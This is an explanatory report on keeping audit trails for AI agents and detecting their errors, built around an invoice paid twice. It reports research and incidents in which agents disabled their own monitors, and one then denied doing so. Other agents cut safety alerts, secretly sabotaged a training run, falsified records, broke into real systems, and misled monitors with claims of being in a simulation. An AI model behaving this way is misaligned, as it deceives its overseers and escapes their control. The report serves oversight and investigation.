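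Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required organisations with zero retention to accept some retention if they want to use its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the period as 30 days for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI is testing a way to detect misuse across several interactions without keeping the data. Both companies designed their approaches for their own misuse monitoring, not to help customers investigate their agents.

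Anthropic keeps transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions on users' own machines for much longer, six years by default. Businesses can retrieve these transcripts through its Compliance API. Anthropic doesn't capture these sessions for customers with zero retention.

In the invoice case, the provider's copy of the 18 June run would normally be gone by 18 July. If the company discovered the duplicate in a supplier's statement on 30 September, it would be more than two months too late to get that copy. With zero retention there would be no copy, so nobody could check the company's ledger against the provider's, the kind of comparison Dai and colleagues made.

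### How long the company should keep its own records

The company should base its own retention period on how long a problem can go unnoticed. If its financial year starts on 1 January and the auditor finishes in April of the following year, an error from the first day could go unnoticed for 16 months. Keeping records for 18 months would cover this and leave some time to investigate. Sharif's draft recommends 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others, and the EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months. All of these periods are too short here.

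Some records can be deleted sooner. The company could keep the short entries and payment records for 18 months, but delete full copies of routine emails after six. A forged email might then be deleted before the auditor finds the payment it caused, so the full copy of any email that changed a supplier's bank details should be kept for the full 18 months. Once someone suspects an incident, the company should stop all scheduled deletion of related records, including those that look routine.

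### Deleting personal data while keeping the chain

Long retention can conflict with privacy law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. The right has exceptions, such as when another law requires the company to keep the data, but these won't cover every email an agent has read. If the records are in a hash chain, deleting one to comply looks the same as tampering.

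The simplest solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. In Mih's design, the log contains only hashes, and the contents are in separate storage. The company can erase an email from that storage while its hash stays in the log, and later proofs still work. If the company uses write-once storage, it should lock only the hashes, because it couldn't erase a locked email before the set date.

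Under Sharif's draft, if the contents are already in the chain, the company replaces the record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's number, time, original hash and link to the previous record. In the three-payment example, a tombstone for record 2 would omit the 48,000 euros but keep the hash 4380. This hash matches the value in record 3, so an auditor can follow the chain past the deletion. However, the auditor can no longer check what the record contained, and has to rely on other evidence that the deletion was legitimate. The company should therefore record who requested the deletion, who approved it and when.

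The tombstone format sets the outcome field to "success", even if the original record was of a refused or failed payment. An investigator who counts outcomes must therefore exclude tombstones.

Another method is to encrypt each record's contents and destroy the key when the contents must be deleted. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that destroying a single event's key isn't enough in its design, because anyone with the batch key can calculate it again. The batch keys can likewise be recalculated from a master key. A company that expects erasure requests should give each record its own random key. The per-event keys are still useful in an audit, because the company can give an auditor the keys to three events in a log of 1,000 without exposing the rest.

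Even a hash can reveal personal data if the original has few possible values. Someone with a list of the company's suppliers could hash each account number and look for a match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the contents before hashing them, and deleting that number along with the contents. *Agent Flight Recorder* says that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, what the remaining metadata reveals and the retention policy.

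When the retention period ends, the company can delete old records in bulk. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets it prove to an auditor that it deleted only records covered by an agreed rule, such as those more than 18 months old.

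## Task boards and agents' own reports as evidence

With a hash chain and an outside witness, the company could prove that nobody has changed the status of invoice 2291 since 18 June. The status would still be "paid", with no sign that the money went out twice, because protecting a record also preserves its mistakes. This matters most for task boards and agents' closing messages, which a busy manager will probably look at first because they are short and easy to read.

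### What a "done" status proves

A "done" status proves that someone with write access to the board set it. If every agent has its own login and the board stores the time of each change, the board also shows which agent set the status and when. The status doesn't show that the work was done. Like an agent's closing message, it comes from the agent whose work is being checked, so an auditor would give it less weight than an entry in a bank's ledger.

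A status that an agent reports honestly can still mislead, because the agent usually decides for itself whether it has finished, using the same understanding of the task that guided its work. If it misread the assignment, it will probably misjudge the result in the same way. The invoice agent received a success message from the payment service, and nothing in that message indicated an earlier payment.

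On most boards, each new status also replaces the previous one. If the agent had set invoice 2291 to "payment failed" after the timeout at 10:02:41 and to "paid" at 10:02:46, the only sign of a problem would have been on the board for five seconds.

A task board item also describes the assignment, not everything the agent did to complete it. An agent that can't open a supplier's invoice might make a private folder public so that another tool can read the file. The board would still list "Pay invoice 2291" as "done", with no record that the folder is now public.

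The larger a task item is, the more detail its status leaves out. If the company creates one item a day called "Pay today's invoices", a single status covers 412 invoices and about 10,000 tool calls. If 411 invoices go well and one doesn't, the agent has to mark the whole item either "done" or "not done".

A task board has no item for work that nobody assigned. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat service, permanent memory and the ability to run commands, and let twenty researchers try to break them for two weeks. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, carried out most requests from people who didn't own them. One agent gave such a person a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. A board of the owner's tasks would not show any of this work.

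An agent's silence is just as ambiguous, because a check that never ran would look the same to the owner as one that found nothing. OpenClaw, the software behind these agents, starts a routine check every 30 minutes and suppresses the agent's reply if nothing needs attention. During the study, scheduled checks often failed to run.

### What boards show well

A task board is good evidence of who asked for a piece of work, what they asked for and who took it on. Someone usually writes the item before anybody knows how the work will turn out, so the wording is unlikely to be an excuse made up later. If two copies of the invoice agent worked on invoice 2291, the board would show which one was assigned to it.

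The wording matters most when one agent hands work to another. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes an example that OpenAI published in October 2026. A user asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model to copy a piece of code for running models from a reference version, without changing the user's existing tools. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, software that watches agents for misbehaviour. When the Astra agent passed the job to a subagent, it loosened this requirement to "as appropriate" to the reference code. Both agents treated the new wording as permission to remove the monitor, and the migration removed it.

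If each handover had created a board item with the full text of the request, a reviewer could have compared the two items and seen that the requirement had become weaker. The statuses would not have shown this, because both items would have been marked "done".

### Reports that contradicted the facts

The Astra agent told the user that the work was finished and didn't mention the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said it had not. Both agents had taken the wording as permission to drop the monitor, so the subagent's role doesn't explain this answer. The migration had also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent, so anyone who relied on the tests would have seen them pass because the monitor was gone. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) gives 6 October as the date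 of discovery.

Three days earlier, another OpenAI agent had produced a report that was literally true but misleading. A researcher had told it not to post anything in Slack, a workplace chat service, while it searched for employee feedback. The agent applied this instruction to automatic safety alerts as well, and its subagent emptied the alerts' recipient lists. The agent then told the researcher only that no messages had been sent. According to Zorz, the monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received an alert.

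In the study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. With the researcher's approval, it wiped its own email setup instead and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The next day Ash published an account of the incident that included the words "Nuclear options work". Both statements came from Ash, so an investigator could not treat the second as independent confirmation of the first.

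A researcher asked a second agent, Jarvis, to list all emails from the past 12 hours, and it returned six. When the researcher asked it to cross-check, it returned 18. Nothing about the first list suggested that it was incomplete. These cases show that failures like this happen with ordinary tools, but the researchers were trying to cause them and did not estimate how often they occur.

Agents can also overstate the damage they have done. In July 2025, an agent from the programming platform Replit deleted the live database of a project by Jason Lemkin, a software investor. According to Lemkin, the agent reported that the deletion was irreversible, but a rollback restored the data. An owner who trusted the report could have lost the data permanently.

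*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) gives a clear example of a true status that conceals sabotage. In its simulation, an agent at an AI company manages a training run meant to remove certain internal features from a model. One such agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had objected to the experiment. It put a file of zeros where the training program would load it instead of the approved data. The program ran for three hours, removed nothing and ended normally. The agent posted "COMPLETED successfully (Exit 0)", which was true because exit code 0 means only that a program ended without an error. Someone who checked the run's diagnostic measurements might have noticed the problem, because they had barely changed.

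When the simulated project leader then asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary left out any local changes, the agent disclosed the zeros. Specific questions are therefore worth asking, but the Astra agent's denial shows that the answers also need checking.

Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in one of 20. Ten other models never did in 200 runs combined, although most sometimes blocked or changed the work openly. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce sabotage and refined this one partly against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these results can't be used to estimate how often sabotage happens in real use. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

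Agents may also alter the records used to check a report. In another simulation, a founder closing a company has told investors to expect 180,000 dollars. The founder asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet of the company's assets and points to a line showing a 35,000-dollar transfer to the founder's own account. An agent running on GPT-5.5 removed the line and added a general reserve, so that the total came to exactly 180,000 dollars. The spreadsheet then matched the announcement, and a reader would need the bank statements to find the difference.

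DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs of this simulation, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The agents were usually following the founder's instructions, which is a different problem from an agent hiding its own actions, but the altered records mislead an investigator just as much.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects 44 cases of agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and engaged in some form of deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) includes cases of agents falsifying evidence that they had completed a task, in one case with a screenshot of a mock application. METR selected the cases for interest and relied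 heavily on what companies chose to publish, so they don't show how often agents behave this way.

The agent did not effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its transcript or other logs in any of the 44 cases, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. The October incidents at OpenAI make this less reassuring, because one agent cut off the alerts and another removed a monitor. Comparing an agent's report with its transcript is still one of the best ways to find a false claim, as long as the agent can't change the transcript.

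### How often agents report falsely

There are few measurements of how often agents misreport their work, and those come with large caveats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that counts misleading statements in agents' closing messages after programming tasks, including false claims to have completed actions or run checks. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the task required a search tool that wasn't available, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose the programming tasks to provoke dishonesty and doesn't expect the rates to match those in normal use.

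OpenAI's simulation of its own employees' work is a better guide. The company took 54,218 past programming tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation and had each model generate a new one. Another AI model simulated the tools' replies, and a monitor then checked for eleven categories of misbehaviour.

| Share of tasks with a flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Less serious (severity 1 or 2) | 19.46% | 13.62% |
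| Serious (severity 3 or above) | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The less serious flags include exaggerated claims of success along with many other faults, so the monitor must have caught fewer false completion reports than the totals in the table. It could have missed others.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction. Apollo warns that Astra's low rate is not substantial evidence of good behaviour, because the model often wrote that it was being evaluated and the testing lasted only three days.

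For everyday management, it is reasonable to read the board and check some of its entries, because most reports appear to be accurate and quick to check. About 86% of Astra's simulated tasks had no flags of any kind, and looking up a payment number takes a minute.

The argument is much weaker in an investigation, which starts because something may have gone wrong. In Li's tests, agents usually declared the task completed even when they had duplicated an action. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks go wrong, and the agent reports "done" for the other 980 and for 18 of the 20 failures. Then 98% of the "done" reports are accurate (980 of 998), but the agent's reports reveal only two of the 20 failures.

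### Reasoning text as evidence of motive

Many models write a chain of thought before they act, and this text can show what an agent considered. In the simulated training run, Gemini first wrote in its reasoning that cancelling the job would alert the team. It then wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly," and described the file of zeros that it went on to create. When a plan like this comes before an action and closely matches it, the plan is strong evidence of deliberate concealment.

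The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of an honest mistake. Lynch and colleagues, citing studies from 2023 and 2025, treat reasoning text with caution because it may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

OpenAI measured how much a model's reasoning reveals about its behavior, using a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In these tests, a second model reads part of the record and answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. Second models that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the actions and outputs, so this text is worth keeping if a company can get it. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because it was shorter and sometimes empty. In two of the test settings, a change the researchers introduced shifted Astra's answers, but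 its reasoning gave a plausible but unrelated justification, so an investigator who relied on it would record the wrong reason for those answers.

Astra can also shape its reasoning text on request. OpenAI told models to follow rules while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. In reasoning texts of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. When told to think about something other than the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

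Most of these results show what the model can do when told to, not what it does in ordinary work. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can use unrelated text to hide the complex reasoning a hard task requires. However, in some cases Astra shortened its reasoning after merely learning that a monitor would read it.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less revealing. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks could learn to write whatever scores well. OpenAI found no clear evidence that the reasoning became less revealing in these cases, but it expects that enough pressure of this kind would have that effect.

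Customers may get only a summary of a model's reasoning or an encrypted block, as with Codex. Even Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's reasoning with GPT-5.5's. A summary can omit an important sentence, so the audit trail should indicate whether it contains the original text or a summary.

An agent's later explanation of its motives is weaker evidence than the reasoning it wrote at the time. When an investigator asks the agent why it did something, the model writes new text based on what its input now contains. If the harness has replaced the early part of the run with a shorter version, the original reason may be missing from that input, and the model can still produce a fluent answer.

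In both October incidents at OpenAI, the agents considered whether to keep the monitoring in place before weakening it, but the company says it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. ABC News reports that OpenAI thinks it could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pushed too hard to finish the job. To find out more, OpenAI plans to restart the agents repeatedly from the same point, run pairs of matched tests and examine the models' internal activity. Few companies could do all of this, so an investigator at the invoice company should quote the reasoning text, compare it with the tool calls and leave the motive open if the two don't settle it.

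### Making a board item checkable

The company can fix most of the board's weaknesses without replacing it. The board should keep every status change as a separate entry, with the time and the login that made it. Each claim of completion should link to the result, and something other than the agent should confirm it. With these changes, the item for invoice 2291 would look like this:

| Time | New status | Set by | Link |
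|---|---|---|---|
| 09:51:30 | Approved, one payment of 48,000 euros | Finance manager | Record 1 |
| 10:02:10 | In progress | Invoice agent, copy 7 | Record 2 |
| 10:02:41 | Result unknown | Harness | Record 4 |
| 10:02:46 | Reported paid | Invoice agent, copy 7 | Payment 802 |
| 18:00:00 | Check failed, two debits | Program that reads the bank's ledger | Payments 801 and 802 |

The agent's login can set "reported paid", but only the program that reads the ledger can set "verified paid". It does so when it finds exactly one debit for the approved amount.

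The link should lead to the result in the system of record. A screenshot or a spreadsheet that the agent can edit isn't enough, as the mock application and the founder's asset list show. For a programming task, the link should open the exact list of changes to the code. In the Astra case, the list would have included the removal of the monitor and the rewritten test, neither of which was assigned.

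A program can find unassigned work by listing the day's tool calls that changed something but belong to no item. This works only if the harness fills in the task field of each record correctly. The company should also split large items, ideally so that each covers one intended outcome, such as one invoice.

A run that stops early needs its own status, and "stopped, effects not checked" would be more accurate than "failed". OpenAI monitors how customers' agents use its models and can stop a request, but its guide for programmers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an action may already have finished by then. Stopping the request doesn't undo that action. The guide advises customers to preserve the tool calls and related records, and to have the person responsible compare what the agent did with the intended work.

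Any check on an agent's work has to be outside the agent's control. A passing test proves little if the agent can rewrite it, so the company should keep its acceptance tests where the agent can't change them.

Using a second AI model as the checker is cheap, but the checker can give false labels. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which an agent had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the agent had complied. The correct answer was always "no". When the prompt warned that answering "no" would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt said that answering "yes" would have this effect, it gave the wrong label in 3.3%. In some of the reasoning texts, the judge acknowledged the refusal and then chose the false label because of its expected effect on training.

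Judges from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, between 1.1% and 14.4% for the four models reported. But the transcripts dealt with subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the comparison isn't a fair ranking. It is also weak evidence about how well a judge would check invoices. Stricter definitions reduced the Claude models' errors to between 6.7% and 23.3%, partly because several judges declined to answer. The company could therefore give its checking model a precise rule, let it answer "can't tell" and leave out the consequences of its answer.

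### Checking a sample of completed items

A program can compare every "paid" item with the bank's ledger, so the company doesn't need to sample those. A person has to read the correspondence to check an item such as "Resolve the dispute with supplier 118", and nobody has time to do this for every item.

Suppose a manager picks 60 completed items at random, checks each one and finds no false claim. If the share of false items is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is

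(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 0.049. The manager can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the items are false. In a quarter with 2,000 completed items, nearly 100 could still be false.

A lower limit requires a much larger sample. The times below assume three minutes per item.

| False rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Items to check, with none false | Time |
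|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |

If the manager finds one false item among the 60, the upper limit rises from 4.9% to about 7.7%. The calculation assumes that the manager catches every false item in the sample. If the manager catches only half of them, finding none in 60 rules out only rates above about 9.7%.

The company must draw the items at random after the agents have finished, because an agent that could tell which items someone would check might take more care with those. But a random sample is as likely to include a dispute over 40 euros as one over 40,000, so the company should check every item that meets its materiality tests and sample the rest.

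Before starting, the manager has to define what counts as false. Invoice 2291 would pass a check of whether the company had paid it, but would fail a check of whether the company had paid it exactly once.

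## Dashboards and alerts: noticing a material event

A manager can check a sample of completed items to estimate how many reports were false last quarter, but that won't alert anyone right after the agent pays an invoice twice. Companies usually rely on dashboards and alerts for that, but a dashboard contains far less information than the records behind it.

### From event to dashboard figure

The 99.8% on the invoice company's dashboard comes out of five steps, each of which can discard something.

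| Step | What the software does | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Receives an event from the harness for each payment request | Retries inside the payment library, and everything that happens at the bank |
| Sample | Keeps all the events or a fixed share of them | Any event outside the sample |
| Aggregate | Divides 412 successes by 413 requests | Which invoice failed, its amount and what happened next |
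| Threshold | Compares the result with a limit, such as 99% | Any problem too small to cross the limit |
| Display | Rounds 99.758% to 99.8% and colours it green | The exact figure |

Aggregation is the biggest problem in this case. The single failure that leaves the day's success rate at 99.8% would give 98.1% for an hour with 52 requests and 99.99% for a month with 9,000. With a limit of 99%, only the hourly rate would trigger an alert. But an hourly alert would also go off after every isolated timeout, and it would identify only the failed request. The company's mistake was the second payment, which the dashboard counts as a success and which therefore raises the rate very slightly.

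A more useful figure would be the number of euros the bank debited minus the number the manager approved. It should be zero once the bank has processed the day's payments, and on 18 June it would be 48,000. This works because the two amounts come from different sources, whereas the success rate comes entirely from the harness.

Missing data can also be mistaken for good news. If the software that collects the data crashes, a chart of errors per minute may drop to zero and stay there. The dashboard should show "no data" when the harness's heartbeats stop arriving.

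### What sampling loses

Storing every event in a monitoring system is expensive, so many companies keep only a sample of traces. A trace is the linked set of events from one piece of work. A system that keeps a random 1% of traces has a 99% chance of losing an event that occurs only once.

Sampling works much better for faults that recur. If a fault occurs in *n* separate traces, the chance of keeping at least one example is

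1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance that a random 1% sample includes at least one occurrence of an event reaches 50% when the event happens 69 times and 95% when it happens 299 times. The sample will therefore reveal a payment service that times out all day, but will probably miss a duplicate payment that happens only once.

An investigator needs both requests to recognise the duplicate. If the system samples each request separately, it keeps both one time in 10,000. If it samples by trace identifier and both requests share one, it keeps both one time in 100.

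The system can instead choose which traces to keep after a piece of work ends. It keeps every trace that contains a material event, an error or an unknown outcome, plus 1% of the rest. If 0.5% of traces meet those tests, the system keeps about 1.5% of all traces instead of 1%. It has to store every trace until the work ends, and it can still lose a material event that the tests miss. The company should use sampling only for its monitoring system and keep the complete audit trail.

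### Why most alerts are false

Even without sampling, a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when material events are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of material events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless actions. An agent takes a million actions, ten of which are material:

- Real alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The monitor raises about 1,010 alerts, of which about ten (1%) are real. Reading them all at six minutes each would take 101 hours.

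Whether this is practical depends on how much time reviewers have. The invoice agent makes 10,000 calls a day, which would produce ten alerts, or an hour's work. A large company with a million actions a day would need more than a dozen full-time reviewers. In both cases, a reviewer sees about a hundred false alarms for each real one and may start to dismiss alerts without reading them properly.

Reviewers sometimes dismiss real problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related failure in the company's checks on training environments, the simulated tasks it uses to train models. Automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

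Checking fewer harmless actions helps much more than improving the monitor's 99% catch rate, because the monitor already finds nearly all ten events. Suppose only 20,000 of the million actions change something or send data outside, and all ten material events are among them. If the monitor checks only those actions, it raises about 20 false alerts instead of 1,000, and about a third of its alerts are real. But it no longer checks reads, such as the one in which the agent opened a forged email.

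### Recovering what a dashboard displayed

After an incident, someone may ask what the finance manager could have seen on the dashboard that day. The company often can't answer, because many dashboards query the current data each time someone opens the page and don't store what they display.

By September, the same page may show a different figure for 18 June. Some events may have arrived late, the monitoring system may have replaced minute-by-minute data with daily averages to save space, or someone may have edited the query or the limit. If a programmer decides in July that a timeout followed by a successful retry should count as one success, the page for 18 June will then show 412 successes out of 412. An investigator could conclude that the manager had no sign of a problem, although the original page included a failed request.

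To recover the original page, the company needs three things:

- **The query**, including its limits and the version of the software that ran it.
- **The data version**, such as the number of the last event included. This is enough if the log accepts only new entries.
- **A snapshot** of the figures on the page, with the time.

An investigator can use the query and the data version to repeat the calculation, then check the result against the snapshot. If the company has deleted the underlying data, the snapshot is the only evidence left. Snapshots take up little space. A dashboard with 50 figures, saved every minute at 16 bytes per figure, produces about 420 MB a year.

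A snapshot doesn't show that anyone looked at the page, so the company also needs the dashboard's access log. For each alert, it should save the same three items, along with the recipient and the time they opened it.

### Detection methods and their costs

A company can detect material events in several ways, and the cheapest methods tend to cover the least.

| Method | Typical delay | Main costs | What it misses |
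|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on material actions | Seconds | Writing and updating the rules | Anything nobody thought of |
| Reconciliation with systems of record | Hours to a day | Access to outside records, and staff time to explain differences | Actions that no system of record covers |
| AI monitors reading transcripts | Seconds to days | Extra model calls and false alarms | Unsampled actions, and actions with a persuasive excuse |
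| Retrospective searches | Weeks to months | Storing all transcripts and searching them | Runs outside the search, and deleted transcripts |

### Rules and the UK institute's July incident

The limits in the company's materiality table are rules that software can apply without understanding what an agent is trying to do. A rule can also flag an incident that its author did not foresee.

The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a good example. In July 2026, AISI was giving agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and had left internet access open so that they could download tools. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

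The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. The agent had also created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved.

The alert exposed only part of the problem. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, the earliest on 25 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

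The detection depended partly on luck. The agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. If it hadn't needed Tor, the same actions might have continued unnoticed, because AISI allowed ordinary internet connections. The alert came from general security monitoring after the traffic had left. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now adding it.

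### Reconciliation and the double payment

Reconciliation means comparing two independently produced records of the same events and explaining every difference. It can find errors that nobody wrote a rule for.

At 18:00 on 18 June, a program takes the list of payments the manager approved and compares it with the bank's ledger. There are 412 approved payments but only 410 debits, which suggests at first that two payments are missing. The program then matches each approval with its debits by invoice number:

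| Approved payments | Debits for each | Total debits | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 408 | Correct |
| 1 (invoice 2291) | 2 | 2 | Duplicate |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Sent after the bank's daily cutoff, due the next morning |

The count was two debits short because three were late and one was a duplicate. Comparing only the day's totals could be worse. If the three late payments added up to 48,000 euros, the same amount as the duplicate, the bank's total would equal the approved total and the duplicate would stay hidden until the next day. The program therefore has to match individual payments, and it should keep each unexplained difference open until someone resolves it.

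The program also needs a record from outside the harness. Comparing the harness's successful requests with the approvals would show no discrepancy, since there are 412 of each.

The 18:00 check finds the duplicate almost eight hours after the payment. An hourly check against the payment service's log would find it by 11:00, while there may still be time to stop or recall the transfer. The daily comparison with the bank would still be necessary in case the payment service's log is wrong.

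Matching is easy when both records contain the invoice number. Otherwise, the program has to match them by supplier, amount and date, and people have to sort out the uncertain cases. If 2% of the day's 412 payments need five minutes of review each, that takes about 40 minutes a day.

Some material events produce no mismatch for the program to find. If a forged email leads the agent to change a supplier's account number, and the manager approves a payment to the new account, the approval and the debit match. To catch this, the company has to compare the account number with one it obtained separately, such as the one in the signed contract. Reconciliation is even less help with an agent that reads confidential files, because no ledger records how many files it should have read.

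### AI monitors reading transcripts

Unlike a fixed rule, an AI model that reads transcripts can detect when an agent has misread an instruction or is working around a restriction.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the monitors the company used on its own agents in April 2026. One monitor read only the agents' replies, and a second also read the prompts, which contain the conversation so far. The second monitor covered 25% of the exchanges in which the most common types of agent took an action, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. It also read everything the first one flagged.

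A monitor that reads a 25% sample of exchanges can see more than 25% of the actions in a long run, because each prompt includes earlier actions. If the system picks exchanges independently, an action followed by ten others has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.75¹¹) of appearing in at least one exchange that the monitor reads, while the last action in the run has only a 25% chance.

The monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it read, ten times the false-alarm rate in the earlier calculation. A second filter removed 95% of these flags, and researchers reviewed about 50 transcripts a week by hand. When Anthropic planted five test transcripts in a day's traffic, the filter passed four of them on for review.

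The same filter didn't pass on two real incidents to a researcher. In both, an agent running on Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster, and the monitor flagged the deletions. Anthropic thinks the filter probably left them out because it concentrated on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. The invoice company would want to know about any mass deletion, so it should build its own materiality tests into both the first monitor and the second filter.

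Monitors also do worse on long transcripts. On one set of difficult test cases, Anthropic's monitor caught 87% of attacks. When researchers put 200,000 tokens of harmless material before each attack, it caught 63%, and with another 200,000 tokens after the attack, it caught 32%. Anthropic notes that the last setup is less like its real system, which runs the monitor many times during a transcript. These results are a good reason to check a run as it proceeds instead of reading it once at the end.

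An agent's reasoning text can mislead a monitor as well as a person. In one cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions because it accepted the simulation claim as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

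Removing the reasoning isn't always better, though. In another incident, an Anthropic research model broke into a real company's systems. The monitor caught this mainly because the model's reasoning described the harm. The monitor flagged none of the instructions, tool calls or results on their own. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raises a flag, but this roughly doubles the number of model calls and adds false alarms.

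A monitor can also act before a tool call runs. Since the July incidents, Anthropic has used a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking prevents damage that an alert would only report, but false alarms interrupt legitimate work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a monitor would mistakenly stop about ten of the invoice agent's 10,000 daily calls. It would make sense to block payments and bank-detail changes that the monitor flags, but only send alerts about flagged reads.

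Anthropic had a gap in its monitoring where these incidents occurred. It watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### Anthropic's retrospective searches

A retrospective search looks through old transcripts for events that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic looked through 141,006 evaluation runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be closed.

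By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest dating from April. In each, Claude had gained access to a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at that point hadn't detected anything.

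In one of these cases, PyPI's security systems reacted much faster, removing the malicious program after about an hour, though 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. But Anthropic didn't learn of the upload until its own search. An outside organisation can stop an agent's action without knowing whose agent it was, so its operator can't rely on hearing about it.

The July search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic explains that it had relied on AI agents for the search because there was so much data and it wanted to disclose quickly. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff found more runs with internet access. One contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems.

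Anthropic then searched far more widely. It ran a simple scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. At an assumed one cent per review, this would cost $92,000, compared with $4.8 million for all 481 million. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

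Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, but four examples are too few to show how many others the search might have missed. The search also didn't rule out less serious cases. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several, including cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee.

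The July search failed because it didn't cover all the relevant transcripts. A company should start by listing every place it stores transcripts, including the logs of subagents and outside testing partners, and count how many runs it has searched in each. It also has to keep the transcripts long enough. If Anthropic had deleted them after 30 days, as it normally does with customers' API data, it could not have found the January incident in August.

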